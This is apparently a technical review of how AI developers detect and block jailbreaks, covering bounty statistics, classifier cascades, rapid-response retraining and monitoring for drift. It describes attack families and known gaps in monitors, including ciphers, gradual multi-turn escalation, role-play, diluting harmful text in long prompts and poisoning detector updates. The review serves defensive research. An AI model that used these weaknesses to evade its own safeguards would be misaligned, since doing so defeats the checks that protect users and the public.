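The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If testers should find λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance that they find exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

One discovery is compatible with a wide range of averages. Testers would find one or none 2.5% of the time if the true average for a test of this size were 5.57, and at least one 2.5% of the time if it were 0.025. Dividing these limits by 198,000 attempts gives a range of about 0.01 to 2.8 discoveries per 100,000 attempts. This range includes the best estimate for every other system in the table, even the oldest.

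Direct comparisons between the systems lead to a similar conclusion. If the production system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, it would have at most one of their six combined vulnerabilities about half the time. If it were as easy to break as the oldest design, it would have at most one of their fourteen combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on the oldest one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

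The absence of an attack that got answers to all eight questions is also weak evidence. Testers found four such attacks on the oldest design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 198,000 attempts would find 1.1 on average and none about a third of the time.

Ranking the newer systems would take much more testing. Suppose the two-stage cascade's rate were known to be exactly 0.88 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, and testers kept finding them in the production system at 0.5 per 100,000. The upper end of the production system's interval would fall below 0.88 only after about 13 discoveries, which would take about 2.6 million attempts. At the pace of the first test, that would be more than 22,000 hours of work.

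Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they treat attempts as independent. One participant may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so 198,000 attempts contain much less information than 198,000 separate attacks would. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the two-stage and production systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants practice questions with marking criteria, and raising the top payment to $35,000. Better-prepared attackers would tend to make the newer systems look weaker than they are, while harder questions would tend to make them look stronger.

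Bounty results also depend on the attackers' skill, their tools and the time they choose to spend. No bounty participant found a single attack that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find such universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no comparable expert result for the production system alone, although it thanks the UK and US government AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

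### Two-stage systems at other developers

OpenAI's cascade instead starts with a lightweight detector that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Conversations on those topics go to a "safety reasoner", a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It identifies which category of threat, if any, a response falls into and blocks high-risk responses.

A topic filter is harder to fool in one way, because it flags ordinary biology and so also flags a weapons request disguised as ordinary biology. To avoid escalation, an attacker has to hide the subject altogether. The drawback is that the filter also escalates a lot of legitimate science and security work to the more compute-intensive reasoner, so the compute saved depends on how much of the traffic concerns those topics.

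OpenAI added activation-based detectors to this system in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they monitor the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. Some work alongside the older topic filters, and a flag from any of them escalates the conversation. Others trigger the pauses that OpenAI uses in higher-risk cases while the reasoner checks the answer. OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September.

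The GPT-5.6 card also gives the catch rate of the whole cascade on a deliberately difficult set of examples:

| Domain | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure probably counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, the two cybersecurity checks mostly miss the same cases, because checking prompts as well as answers adds less than one percentage point to the share caught. If their mistakes were independent, the two checks would together catch about 95%. Checking more of the conversation seems to help less when the same detectors are used.

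The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live access to the reasoner's chain of thought. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

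Google DeepMind developed a cascade for requests that could help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. Anthropic's production system has no such upper threshold, so even the most suspicious exchanges get a second reading. Google's system saves that computation, but it has no way to correct the probe when an extreme score is wrong.

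When the cascade sent 8% of cases to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Another setting did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The work informed Google's decision to use probes in its public Gemini products.

Kramár and colleagues had particular trouble with long prompts. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage, because 50 harmful tokens in a 50,000-token document make up only 0.1% of the average. Letting the probe learn which tokens to emphasise caused too many false alarms on long text. One of their better designs averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This suppresses isolated spikes but keeps a harmful passage from being averaged away across the rest of the document. They could train this design on short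 prompts and still use it on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

These probes read only the user's prompt. The changes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the team cites earlier research suggesting that such attacks may be extremely difficult or even impossible to stop.

Longer tasks are also harder to monitor, because an agent may take hundreds of harmless steps before or after a harmful one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation from one token to the next. The team also labelled each request, action or explanation separately instead of giving the whole conversation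 one label, so the probe can learn to raise its score at a harmful request and lower it again when the model refuses.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments in recorded agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. The team set both to flag no more than 5% of a challenging set of harmless sessions. This limit is not comparable to the 0.05% that Anthropic reports, because Anthropic measured ordinary traffic. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, Beam produced text only 0.6% more slowly.

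Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had carried out on Beam. They estimate that the probe would have reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Some of those flags may have come too late to keep harmful text from the user. The attacks were also recordings, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

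## Retraining a detector from a few new attacks

When an attack gets past a cascade, the developer can retrain one of its detectors to catch that attack and others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed building a defence around this kind of retraining. They pointed out that nobody had made a language model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that outsiders had broken some of the best defences within hours of release. A developer might therefore do better to watch for successful attacks and block each new family before many people can use it.

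### From one attack to an updated detector

The process starts with a jailbreak that has already worked. A language model reads it, summarises the strategy and writes new attacks that use the same strategy to ask for other forbidden things. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. Automated red-teaming also uses a language model to write attacks, but it searches for new kinds, while proliferation tries to stay close to a known one. The team generated about 1,000 variants of each kind of attack.

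The developer then trains the detector on a mix of the variants and harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, a detector could get a perfect training score by flagging everything. In the version that worked best, the team used 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts, and made one training pass through them. They updated only a small set of added parameters, which keeps training short.

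Retraining changes the detector's scores, so the old threshold may block many more or many fewer harmless requests. The team therefore reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate on the harmless training prompts the same. Otherwise, some of the improvement might have come from refusing more requests. Once the threshold is reset, the developer can release the update.

Proliferation sometimes produces bad training data. One variant that was supposed to ask for a weapon instead asked how to build a device to warn a community in an emergency. If that variant goes into the training set as an attack, the detector learns to flag a reasonable question. Peng and colleagues report many variants that failed to reproduce the original attack or its purpose.

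### How well the update works

The team built RapidResponseBench to compare ways of updating a defence against six families of attack. Some put a request into a cipher or hide it inside another task, and others lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. Each family has a familiar form, which the defence may learn from, and an unseen variant, such as a different cipher. The variants simulate attackers adjusting a method after the defence changes. The team used different forbidden requests for training, for testing on the familiar forms and for testing on the variants, so a detector could not do well by memorising topics.

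The benchmark tests defenses for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2 checks each prompt before it reaches the model. Peng and colleagues tested five update methods using a few successful attacks from each family, then measured the attack success rate and, on harmless requests from WildChat, the refusal rate.

| Method | What changes after a new attack | Attack success on familiar forms | Attack success on unseen variants |
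|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The input classifier's parameters | Falls over 240-fold | Falls over 15-fold |
| Text patterns | A list of patterns, any of which can block a prompt | Falls over 15-fold | Falls, but clearly less |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of the prompt | Falls | Falls, but clearly less |
| Examples for the detector | The five most similar known attacks, which the input classifier reads with each prompt | Falls | Falls, with a smaller loss of effect |
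| Added instructions | A reminder that the system attaches to the user's prompt | Falls | Sometimes falls further than on familiar forms |

The numbers in the table are averages after the defence had seen one example from each family. If both kinds of attack had started with a 24% success rate, fine-tuning would have reduced that to about 0.1% for the familiar forms and 1.6% for the unseen variants.

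Most of the benefit depended on the generated variants. Fine-tuning on the original examples alone left an average attack success rate of 12% across the two tests, while adding 1,000 variants per family lowered it to about 1.3%. The team repeated examples in the smaller training sets until every set was the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Switching from the weakest to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, but a more capable model did not always do better.

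The text patterns were regular expressions, which match particular sequences of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five tries to write one for each attack or variant, and the pattern could not match any of a fixed set of harmless prompts. That requirement favours narrow patterns. A spam filter made this way might block "free holiday" but miss "complimentary vacation". Extra variants only halved the attack success rate for this method, because each pattern still covered only specific wording. Fine-tuning probably transferred better because a language model trained on the same variants can learn what they have in common.

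Fine-tuning also barely increased refusals on WildChat, partly because the training data included WildChat conversations, which the original Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on. The updated version therefore also learned what harmless requests in that collection look like. A detector already trained on its own service's traffic would gain less from another round.

### What the benchmark assumes

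RapidResponseBench begins after someone has recognised a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify such attacks afterwards, using a check that is too slow or too expensive to run while the user waits. In the benchmark, a classifier with 70 billion parameters performs this check. A developer who never notices an attack has no example from which to generate similar ones, and finding unlabelled attacks is itself difficult.

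The other large assumption is that the next attack will resemble the last one. The team made the unseen variants in advance by altering six known methods, so nobody in the test searched the retrained detector for mistakes. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a developer's rapid response works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

Even when both assumptions hold, the first attack succeeds. That may be acceptable if an attacker needs help over weeks or months, because the developer can intervene before the attacker finishes. But retraining is a poor main defence against misuse that needs only one answer. An attacker who first tries a new jailbreak on a trivial request also gives the developer a chance to see it before it does any damage.

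### Anthropic's use of rapid response

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a new tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, aimed initially at biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the work by Peng and colleagues as an important reason to believe that the company can fix jailbreaks promptly, and sets a target of days to weeks. Anthropic gets examples of new attacks from monitoring past conversations, a bug bounty, firms that watch public forums and black markets, and government testers. According to Anthropic, the government testers' automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company then used to improve its safeguards.

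Before the release, Anthropic tried rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues organised. It split them by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, though putting it into production could add days.

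This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in one way, because people wrote the attacks and nobody designed the later ones as variants of the earlier ones. But they wrote all of them against the old classifier, and many participants had probably kept developing the same ideas from one half to the next, which would make the later attacks easier to predict. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to correct this.

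The same trade-off appeared in June 2026, when a retrained classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked a reported technique in over 99% of cases but, as Anthropic acknowledged, flagged more harmless coding requests. An August update to Fable 5's biology classifier instead cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Changing which biology questions are permitted is a much bigger job than blocking one known technique. Rewriting the rules took several weeks, and the team then had to verify that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research.

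Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, but that attacks that expose a fundamental weakness and need a new kind of defence may take weeks to months. Its choice of response depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is and how well the model still works under it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has since drafted a five-band severity scale based on what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools goes into the lowest band, even if it is public and easy to use.

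### Updates at other companies

Cisco sells safeguards to other businesses and looks for new attacks before its customers meet them. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe a system that collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports every night. It ranks them with this formula:

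priority = (T + 0.5 × M + S + 0.5 × E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the models it affects, and S is the credibility of the source. E combines how easy the attack is to use with how easily Cisco can build a detector for it. The result runs from 0 to 5. An attack with a T of 5 and 4 for everything else gets 4.3, but only 3.3 if S is 1. Preprints get a low S because nobody has reviewed them, so analysts may take longer to get to a serious attack that first appears in one.

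The analysts then write a text pattern as a stopgap while others prepare training data for a better detector. Patterns transferred poorly in the tests by Peng and colleagues, but Swanda and colleagues value them because their effects are predictable. Engineers can run a new pattern over every stored prompt and list which verdicts would change. A retrained model needs days to weeks of further checks.

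*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a system that needs no retraining. GPT-4o checks each answer before the user sees it. When it finds a harmful one, another model writes a rule that blocks prompts with similar wording or meaning. These rules caught 68.5% of the attacks that Slater had kept out of the learning phase. The rest reached the protected model, and the system relied on GPT-4o to stop any harmful answers. One practical advantage of the rules is that an operator can read each one and switch it off.

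Since April 2026, Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated a commercial detector mainly by retraining it. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that an update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the detector needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. People spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples, whereas the headline results of Peng and colleagues used only one. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, and other automated steps check them and retrain the detector. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months.

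Its method for choosing harmless examples addresses a weakness of simple proliferation. When attackers use a new disguise, the system applies it to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the detector can't treat the disguise as proof of harm. When the problem is a new subject, such as helping people to gamble, all the harmless examples concern the same subject, such as requests for advice on avoiding gambling.

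Ming and colleagues also found that a detector facing an unfamiliar threat tends to err in one direction, either missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. The original detector caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests, and it flagged 66.9% of harmless requests that used role-play. For retraining, the system keeps every example that the current detector gets wrong or is unsure about. It also adds some easy examples, with a larger share from the class, harmful or harmless, that the detector already handles well. Training on the hard examples alone lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points in the two cases tested.

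The company's results also show that a repair for one attack may help little against an unrelated one. Five rounds of updates for other threats raised the detector's F1 score on requests disguised in mathematical notation from 58 to 69. The sixth round, which used examples of that disguise, raised it to 97. In 2025, Anthropic expected repeated repairs to make its classifiers more robust, because training on some kinds of jailbreak had improved its detectors against others. Sangfor's detector has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might generalise better. Still, these results suggest that a developer shouldn't assume that training on some attacks will help against others without testing it.

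The system was defeated by only one threat, which used a language with little training data. The models that generate the training examples are also weak in such languages, so the system failed twice and then passed the problem to people. It also handles only single requests, with or without an answer, and would not learn from an attack spread over a long conversation.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the delay of waiting for people to confirm each threat. Their small detector starts an update whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data, and it needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack. When Ming and colleagues tested this design on their six threats, it never started an update for two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so it never learned to catch them.

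### Contamination of the update process

Rapid response lets attackers influence what the detector learns. With the rule-based method that Anthropic uses for its classifiers, the developer decides what the training examples should contain. Rapid response instead starts with an attacker's own text, from which a language model writes thousands more examples that may be used to train a live detector within days. Research from June 2026 found that contaminating about 1% of the training data this way could make the updated detector reject chosen kinds of harmless requests or miss attacks.

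Either result could help an attacker, since missed attacks give access to forbidden help and false alarms can disrupt a service or push its operator to loosen the threshold. Honest mistakes can do similar damage, as when the emergency warning device became a training example of an attack. Swanda and colleagues note that security companies have repeatedly broken their customers' systems with updates that caused huge numbers of false positives.

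Recording where each example came from makes both problems easier to repair. Cisco's database links every prompt to its source, its labels and how different detectors classified it. If a report turns out to be false or hostile, engineers can look for the examples that came from it and retrain the detector without them. Restoring the previous detector is not enough if the bad examples stay in the training set, because the next update will use them again.

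Sangfor trains every update from the same original model, using all the examples it has kept so far, so a bad round has no lasting effect on the parameters once the company discards it and its data. Ming and colleagues also kept the human confirmation at the start, even though it slows the process, because it makes the system harder to contaminate.

### Checks before and after release

A developer can catch many faults by testing the new detector on harmless requests that were not in its training data. The labels on these requests have to be extremely accurate. If the developer wants a false positive rate of 0.05%, but 0.1% of the test prompts labeled harmless are really attacks, a perfect detector would flag all of those attacks and appear to have twice the permitted error rate. Raising the threshold to meet the target would then make the detector let attacks through.

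The test set also needs separate groups of specialist questions, since an average for the whole service can hide errors that affect only specialists. Deliberate contamination can also be hard to find, because the attacker can choose a subject that the tests barely cover.

Sangfor's system applies fixed rules to each new version of the detector. It may release the version if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. Otherwise, it gives the detector a second stage of training. After two failures, a person takes over. These rules protect what the detector has already learned, but they set no separate limit on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The team also tracked six general safety benchmarks, and the scores mostly held steady or improved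 over the six updates.

Cisco also tests the new version on live traffic when it can. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it scores real requests but can't block them. Engineers compare its verdicts with the current version's, then move customers over gradually.

The time this takes depends heavily on the volume of traffic. Suppose an update raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. If the two versions run on different traffic, a developer needs about 860,000 exchanges per version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A service with 10 million exchanges a day could collect both samples in around four hours, but one with 10,000 a day would need almost six months.

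Shadow mode greatly shortens this, because both versions run on the same exchanges and only the ones they classify differently matter. In the best case, where the new version flags everything the old one did and a little more, about 80,000 exchanges would be enough, or eight days of traffic for the smaller service. Someone still has to read the newly flagged exchanges, since some may be attacks the old version missed.

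Cisco never alters a version after release, so it can return customers to the previous one immediately if the new one starts blocking legitimate work. This also restores the weakness the update was meant to fix. A separate text pattern can partly cover that weakness while the engineers correct the model.

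## Noticing attacks that no one has labelled

Most of these updates begin when someone confirms that an attack got through. If nobody notices the attack, the developer has no sign that the detector has started to fail. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% raises no error until someone supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks.

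The usual cause of such a fall is drift, a change over time in the attacks and ordinary requests that a detector receives. Attackers find new methods, and harmless users raise new subjects and phrase their requests differently. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen to give a certain false positive rate on old harmless prompts may give a different rate once harmless traffic changes. A detector can therefore get worse even if the attacks stay the same.

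### How a random split hides drift

The standard way to test a detector is to shuffle a collection of labelled prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. If the collection runs from January to December, shuffling puts some of December's attacks into the training data. The test then measures how well the detector recognises attacks similar to those it trained on, whereas a detector released in June has no examples from December. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this temporal bias, and adds that data from a single moment cannot show drift however the tester splits it.

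The difference can be large. In a related field, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports that a detector of attacks on electricity networks scored about 0.96 out of 1 on shuffled data, but 0.80 when trained on the first three-quarters of the same data and tested on the last quarter. The average across eight cut-off points was 0.88, so 0.80 is at the pessimistic end.

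Shuffling also lets a detector learn the style of a data source instead of the signs of an attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. A probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.996 on shuffled data, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it.

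### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures drift directly, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries are real ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked and relabelled them because many of the original labels were wrong.

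The other 3,000 are simulated. The team took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on which ones worked, and drew ten for each day. Half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would be likely to find. The other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, which someone who follows the latest methods might use. The team combined the jailbreaks with different harmful requests so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests. The dates reflect real changes in popularity, but most of the attacks reuse a small set of texts.

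A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The later rate is still low, and much lower than many of those below for unfamiliar attacks. But it is more than 25 times the original rate, and an ordinary test on first-month data would not have shown the increase.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label each week's prompts to retrain the detector is far too expensive for a large service, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. After the first month, the detector labelled each new week's prompts itself, and the team retrained it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct.

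At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that never changed missed about 4% of attacks over the whole period. Weekly self-training reduced this to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

In a simplified example, a detector learns from its own labels. It scores prompts by how closely they resemble known attacks. At first, harmless prompts score 1 and attacks score 8. The detector sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, at 4.5, and updates it each week using only that week's labels. Attackers gradually change their wording, so the attacks' scores fall by 1 a week.

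| Week | Attack score | Threshold in use | Detector's label | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | Attack | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.0 | Attack | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | Attack | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.0 | Attack | 2.5 |

A detector that had kept its threshold at 4.5 would miss the attacks by week 5. The retrained detector still catches them because each week's attacks were close enough to the previous week's for it to label them correctly.

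Now suppose a new kind of attack appears in week 2 with a score of 4. The detector receives 90 harmless prompts, 10 familiar attacks that still score 8, and 10 of the new attacks. It labels the new attacks harmless because 4 is below the threshold of 4.5. That raises the average of its "harmless" group from 1 to 1.3, and the threshold to 4.65. The detector would have caught a variant of the new attack that scores 4.6 before the update, but now misses it.

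On the benchmark, self-training worked less well when the detector started from one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of attacks, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. When it was also retrained only once every two months, it caught 95.5%, no more than a detector that was never retrained. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, didn't help either, probably because those are the prompts it is most likely to mislabel.

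Another problem, which the benchmark hardly tests, is that most of the detector's "attack" labels can be wrong when attacks are rare. About one in six of the benchmark's prompts is a jailbreak, so very few of these labels are false alarms. In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among 10 million daily exchanges, at a 0.1% false positive rate only about 1% of the labels would be right, and retraining on them would mostly teach the detector to block more harmless requests. A live service would need a stricter threshold or a second check before it could use such labels.

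### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Self-training can't correct the detector when it confidently classifies a new attack as harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which checks how a prompt affects a model.

Active monitoring starts after the model has answered and continues only if a moderation tool finds the answer harmful. GPT-4o-mini then separates the harmful request from the surrounding text that may be a jailbreak, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model, Mistral 7B. The ten requests are ones that Mistral 7B normally refuses but answers when a known jailbreak accompanies them. If its answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

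Counting the kinds of harm, and not just the harmful answers, prevents the common mistake of treating repeated answers as evidence of a broad attack. When a prompt is long or written for one purpose, the model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one again. It may then produce ten harmful answers all about the same kind of harm, which count as only one kind.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, though some of those had failed or asked for something fairly innocuous. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all attempts on the same data at the same false positive rate.

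The ranking reversed on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring missed attacks mainly because GPT-4o-mini could not always find the jailbreak when part of the prompt was nonsense.

Active monitoring is better suited to alerting analysts than to retraining a detector automatically, because its false alarms follow patterns. Some come from harmless prompts that contain words such as "wound" or "abuse". Others come from harmful requests that the small model answers without any jailbreak. A detector retrained on these alarms would learn to treat the patterns as signs of a jailbreak, while an analyst can discard the false alarms. A few confirmed examples are then enough to start rapid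 response.

Piet and colleagues tried combining the two methods without human review, by having active monitoring check everything the self-trained detector had passed. This raised the share of attacks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The service with 100 attacks a day would catch about one more attack every ten days and have 10,000 more false alarms every day.

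Active monitoring on its own would produce 100,000 false alerts a day for the same service, so analysts would need similar alerts grouped together.

### Withholding a whole type of attack

Few collections of jailbreaks have reliable dates, so researchers often simulate new attacks by leaving one type out of the training data. The results vary widely, depending mostly on how much the omitted type resembles the others.

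Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, found only a small loss in detection when they withheld a type of jailbreak from training. Their detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on random splits, and between 0% and 8% when they withheld each of five types in turn. It caught every example of two types that closely resembled other types in the training data, and did worst on appeals to ethics, the most distinct type. Even the 8% may be too low, because the team sorted most of the jailbreaks into types using a classifier with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some examples of the withheld type had probably stayed in the training data under another label.

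A test that separated training and test attacks more cleanly gave a much worse result. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, studied prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document tries to override the developer's instructions to the model. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts and withheld from training the attacks that were encoded, split into parts or written in languages other than English. The detector's accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% on the test with withheld types. Calling every prompt in the latter test malicious would have scored 66%. The detector caught only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. The perfect score on the random split is less impressive because 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

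Adding 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks raised the detector's score on part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger model nor more training data of the familiar types had a comparable effect. The detector therefore needed only examples of these attacks to recognise them, which makes finding the first few especially valuable.

### Treating unfamiliar inputs as a signal

One way to find those examples is to look for prompts that differ from the training data, whether or not the detector considers them harmful. AdaptiveGuard, the small detector that updates itself when it meets unusual prompts, does this by measuring a distance:

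d(x, c) = √[(f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c))]

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the detector computes from prompt x, and μ(c) is the average list for training prompts in class c (safe or unsafe). Σ describes how the numbers vary across the training prompts, so a difference counts for less if training prompts often differ in the same way. The detector takes the smaller of the two distances. In the best-performing setting, it calls a prompt unfamiliar if that distance exceeds those of 99% of the training prompts.

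Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten known types and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, which implies it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. After learning each type of attack, it still had an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. Yang and colleagues had already used more than 17,000 other jailbreaks to train the detector to recognise unfamiliar prompts. They also updated it only with attacks it had correctly flagged, never with harmless prompts that looked strange. A live service would receive many of those, such as questions in a new language or about a new product.

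Ming and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried AdaptiveGuard on threats from Sangfor's live traffic. It missed both kinds of misinformation and marked only 20% to 60% of the training examples for the other four threats as unfamiliar. Sangfor's own system compares the meaning of each conversation with its ten nearest training examples, which can reveal a new subject even when the wording is ordinary. It then groups the unusual conversations and alerts human reviewers only when a group contains at least 30. The reviewers decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

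Evidence from several prompts can also reveal a change that no single prompt makes clear. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, describe a monitor that reads a stream of attacks and tests whether any known method could have produced them. For each known method k, it measures how far a prompt's activations are from those typical of the method, then calculates:

p(k) = (1 + number of stored prompts from k that are at least as far away) / (1 + number of stored prompts from k)

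A low p(k) means that the prompt would be unusual for method k. For each method, the monitor averages −log p(k) over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if the lowest of these averages stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. If the averages are 4.1 for method A and 0.8 for method B, for example, there is no alarm, because the prompts fit method B well enough. Someone who switches from one known method to another will therefore rarely trigger the alarm.

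Qian and colleagues tested a monitor by withholding each of eleven attack methods in turn. The monitor detected the withheld method in 45.8% of streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 64.8%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method. Detection depended almost entirely on how different the withheld method was from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98). However, every prompt in these streams was an attack, so a provider would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

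Leong's monitor does not need this separation, because it tracks the scores that a safety classifier gives to all prompts. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored set from normal use and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In simulations, it detected 86.8% of changes without also raising a false alarm on a matching, unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

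After each simulated change, though, every prompt came from the new and mostly harmful set. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, a window of 200 scores will usually contain none, so the monitor has nothing to detect. Harmless variety also causes false alarms, which rose 5.4-fold on mixed real traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. This kind of monitor could warn a developer that its users have changed or that an attack has become very common, but it is unlikely to find the first few uses of a new jailbreak.

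### Newer tests in order of time

JailbreaksOverTime ends in December 2023, and both models and attacks have changed a great deal since. It covers only single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests, nearly all written by people. Attacks that span several messages or are generated by a program may change much faster.

The newest time-ordered evidence comes from Sangfor, whose detector encountered six selected threats between April and June 2026. *Drift Happens* (2026) recommends testing each version of a model on several later periods to show how its performance changes as its training data ages. Ming and colleagues tested every version of Sangfor's detector on all six threats, so their results allow a similar analysis. The table compares the versions just before and just after each threat's update.

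| Threat, in order of arrival | F1 before the update | F1 after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 |
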